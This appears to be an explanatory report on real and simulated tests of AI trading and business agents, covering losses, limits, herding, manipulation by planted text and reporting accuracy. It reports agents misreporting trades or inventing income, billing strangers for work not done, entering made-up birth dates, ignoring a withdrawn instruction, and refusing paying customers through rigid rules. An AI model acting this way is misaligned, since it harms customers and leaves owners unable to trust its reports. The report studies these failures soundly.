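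| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business, real | Build a website, advertise, sell | 77 hours | All 15 businesses lost money | Doing nothing: $0 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won Alpha Arena with a profit of $2,232, and DeepSeek made $489, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. The other four models each lost between $3,081 and $6,267. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for those four, but on either set of figures the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%. Nof1 blamed trading costs for much of the early losses. Gemini made 238 trades, while Claude made 38.

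In a later season, the models switched to trading technology stocks, with $320,000. Gemini 3 Pro led on the first day (ForkLog, *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*, 2025), but after two weeks only Grok 4.2 had made a profit (80eight, *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak*, 2026). All the models in both seasons are now out of date.

Costs also reduced returns in DX Terminal Pro, which charged 2.3% on every trade. At that rate, buying and selling with a whole account 15 times would halve it even if prices never moved. Only 16% of accounts made a profit. All its agents ran on one model, Qwen3-235B, which is also out of date.

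*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of a test by Andon Labs. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business, mostly on advertising. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256. These figures leave out the cost of running the models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the older GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running vending machines with about $15,500, which suggests that real customers are harder to sell to than simulated ones.

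Andon Labs also helped run Anthropic's earlier *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 later made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder. Those models have since been replaced too, but the improvement within a year is a reason not to assume that newer models would repeat any of these losses.

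### Keeping to limits

Agents follow clear numerical rules well. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain. On average, it held 30 percentage points less in stocks than in runs without the rule, and it held less in all six comparisons. When Wang gave three models accounts that let them borrow as much as they already had, none of them borrowed.

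The rule changed how much the agent invested but didn't improve its choice of stocks. A simpler instruction, to hold 30% in cash at all times, raised returns by 12 percentage points in 2022 and lowered them by 21 in 2020. The agent followed Wang's instructions, and the result depended on whether the rule suited the market.

Limits are less dependable when a customer gives two that conflict. In DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues gave customers five sliders, for settings such as risk and trading frequency, and a box for written instructions. Agents mostly followed the sliders. Even with insistent written instructions, agents at the lowest activity setting traded on only 3.95% of their turns, compared with 1.51% for others at that setting. In DXAP, which had the same five sliders, agents routinely followed written instructions over the frequency setting. Customers of either service could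 not have told from the screen whether a slider was a limit or a suggestion.

Withdrawing an instruction didn't always work either. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited the strategy three weeks later. The deleted text had probably survived in the notes the lab kept for each agent between sessions.

The lab also tried to make agents calculate how far a price could move against them before the exchange closed the position. The agents did the calculation in 45% of cases but still bet the same amount. The exchange closed the positions of agents that had stated the danger 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think the agents that did the calculation were already planning aggressive bets.

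Current models apply the same rule differently. Andon Labs required its businesses to deliver within 24 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra applied this so literally that it turned away paying customers. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which could have caused legal trouble. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do this.

The results were worse in a test with a looser goal and fewer rules. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes how another company gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the company had to void the invoices.

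### Risk after losses

There is little sign that agents raise their bets to win back losses, as gamblers may. In DXAP, the customer's risk slider largely determined how much an agent borrowed, and recent profits or losses had no comparable effect.

The agents also failed to reduce their bets when markets became more volatile. Barton and colleagues grouped 6,400 positions by how volatile the coin's price had been, and in every group the median agent borrowed enough to hold five times its stake. A typical hourly price move was 0.31% in the calmest group, or about 1.5% of the stake at that leverage, and 1.75% in the most volatile group, or almost 9% of the stake. The exchange closed out 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

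Stock-trading agents reduced their risk after losses, but at the wrong time. In Wang's replay of 2020, they held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19 and 14% at its low on March 23. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. Although nobody had told them to sell, they behaved much like Scalable Capital's risk limit, which was written to sell.

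Selling reduced the agents' losses as the market fell. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents lost about 16% between the peak and the low, while the market lost 34%. But these agents had only about a tenth of their money in stocks at the low, and stocks then rose 51%, regaining their old peak by August.

| Average return | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 falling market | 2026 rally |
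|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run per period) | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

The trend-following rule, which buys and sells according to moving averages of past prices, beat every agent in 2020 and 2026. Its 67.4% return is overstated because Wang used a list of companies that are large today, many of which did unusually well in 2020. The agents chose from the same list, so they had the same advantage.

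Allowing agents to bet against stocks made their 2020 results worse. They placed those bets after the crash, and the stocks they bet against beat the market by 2.2% over the next five trading days.

### Do many agents make the same trade?

In February 2025, before House Democrats wrote to the SEC about herding, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025).

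In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. In these experiments, each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what others have done. People often ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The models relied mostly on their hints and herded less than people do, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

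The models did herd when the instructions steered them toward maximizing profit and following the crowd was the best choice. That matters because most people who open a trading account want a profit. Separate Fed research, covered by Investment Executive, also found that models' economic decisions are easy to change. The experiments were run in 2025 or earlier, so they too used models that have since been superseded.

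DX Terminal Pro is the clearest case of agents crowding into a trade with real money. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of its 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within an hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That count is weaker evidence of crowding than it seems, because each coin averaged about eight transactions every ten minutes (about 300,000 transactions in 12 coins over 21 days).

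It is also unclear how much of the rush was due to AI. People rush into memecoins too, and the lab had no human comparison group for that hour. But all the accounts ran on one model with similar prompts, and agents are sensitive to what the software shows them. DXAP agents saw a list of the three coins that had risen most, and they bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed.

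The two sets of results may differ because Hansen and Lee gave each model a different hint, so a model that relied on its own information acted independently. Agents in an app often get the same prices, headlines and list, so they can rely entirely on their own information and still make the same trade.

Several simulations support this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites findings that agents misprice assets together when they read the same misleading commentary, and that more capable models act more alike. It also cites an estimate that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters' errors has the same correlation, the relationship is:

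*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)*

Ten forecasters are worth 1.4 independent ones when the correlation between them is about 0.68. At that correlation, a million forecasters would still be worth only about 1.5. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) similarly argues that diversification can't remove the part of trading agents' behavior that comes from a shared model.

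Using different models may not be enough to prevent herding. The six models in Wang's replay came from four companies, and no agent could see what another was doing. They held an average of only 14% in stocks at the low, so few can have stayed heavily invested. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that nobody has tested whether herding or independence is stronger in live markets.

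### Agents that read misleading text

In Wang's test, the five models that traded regularly all favored stocks with positive headlines. An increase of one standard deviation in a stock's news score raised the chance that an agent bought it by up to 4.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3%. Someone who planted a favorable story would therefore have a fair chance of influencing what such agents bought.

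GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines, although their worst week was slightly worse. The study covers only the largest US companies, whose share prices reflect news quickly. Planted stories about small companies would probably do more damage, because fewer people check them.

The survey describes one experiment on deliberate manipulation in a simulated market. A trading program controlled a language model that posted on a made-up social network. The program learned to use these posts to mislead another trader that traded on the network's mood, which raised the program's profits by about half.

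Simple persuasion also works on AI agents. Anthropic's staff talked the model in Project Vend into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Wall Street Journal reporters later got an AI-run vending machine to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Those customers were joking, and the losses were a few snacks and novelties. A trading agent doesn't normally negotiate with strangers, which protects it from this kind of pressure, but it does read text that strangers write, and that text could influence its decisions.

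### Can an owner trust what the agent tells her?

AStockArena gives the best evidence on whether agents report their trading accurately. Liu, Lai and colleagues compared each agent's report of a trade with the actual change in its account. For Qwen3 235B, the two didn't match in 25% of the decisions where it traded. Claude Haiku 4.5's statements about its own holdings, costs or profits had problems in 49% of the decisions where it traded. These figures include some cases that the researchers couldn't verify.

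The newer GPT-6 Sol, one of the models in Robinhood's September demonstration, made none of these errors in 96 trades. In 41 of them, however, the researchers found that its reports misused evidence or left out facts that mattered to the decision. For example, a model might recommend a purchase because revenue has grown without mentioning large losses in the same announcement. Deciding which facts matter takes judgment, but the two people who labeled the older models' trades agreed about 96% of the time.

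An owner who reads such a report gets an accurate account of what the agent bought but a one-sided explanation of why. This matters most when she has to approve the trade, because she may have no other information.

To test whether the omissions cost money, Liu, Lai and colleagues replayed the older models' accounts without the trades that had evidence problems. Returns rose by 8.9 points on average. Removing the same number of trades at random raised returns by about 5.3 points, so most of the gain came from trading less.

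Barton and colleagues found that agents made things up. DXAP agents reported income from funding payments, which traders in crypto futures pay one another, on a practice system that had no such payments. By the lab's count, DX Terminal Pro's agents made something up in 13% of their trades at first and 6% three weeks later. The lab now calculates profits from completed orders and ignores the agents' own figures.

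An agent's report can omit failures that the agent did not detect. In one of the lab's tests, 14.9% of the agents' requests failed even though the system had marked them as delivered. In one 48-hour period, a technical limit left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exit order meant to cap their losses. An agent could truthfully have reported that each position was open, giving its owner no reason to suspect that the exit order was missing.

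### What short tests can say about a crash

A two-week contest can hardly show whether an agent is any good in a normal market. Wang estimated how far each run had beaten the market after allowing for the risks it took. With about a year of data, the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year. It shrinks with the square root of time, so for a fortnight, which is 1/26 of a year, it would be:

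*7.2 × √26 ≈ 37 percentage points a year*

An agent would need to beat the market by more than 70% a year before anyone could rule out luck. Alpha Arena's rankings are even weaker evidence of skill, because leveraged crypto trading is far more volatile than Wang's stock portfolios.

The models themselves also add randomness. On average, two of Wang's runs with the same model in the same period ended 5.2 points apart, compared with a gap of only 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. Barton and colleagues showed models each trading situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two cheaper Qwen models did so in 90–95%. Claude was more consistent, but the quality of its choices was about the same as that of the Qwen models.

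A test in a calm market also can't show how agents behave in a crash. The agents' worst decisions in Wang's replay were selling into the 2020 crash and staying out of the rebound, and a contest held in January 2020 would have shown neither. AStockArena ran while its ten stocks gained 1.7%, and Andon Labs' businesses had three days before Christmas.

Replaying past crashes avoids this problem, but the models may have learned about those crashes in training. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, to rank individual stocks by how they had moved in 2022, its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the real one. For months after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25. This is a reason for caution about results like those in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), which reported that JPMorgan's agents beat a 60/40 portfolio.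 Memory doesn't always help, though. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names didn't improve its forecasts, and Wang's agents sold near the bottom of a crash that was covered in all of their training data.

A replay also uses the prices that people set in 2020, so the price doesn't change if a thousand agents sell at once in the simulation. In a real market it would fall and might prompt other agents to sell. Wang's agents got their orders filled at the next morning's opening price plus a modest cost, which would have been optimistic on a morning like August 24, 2015.
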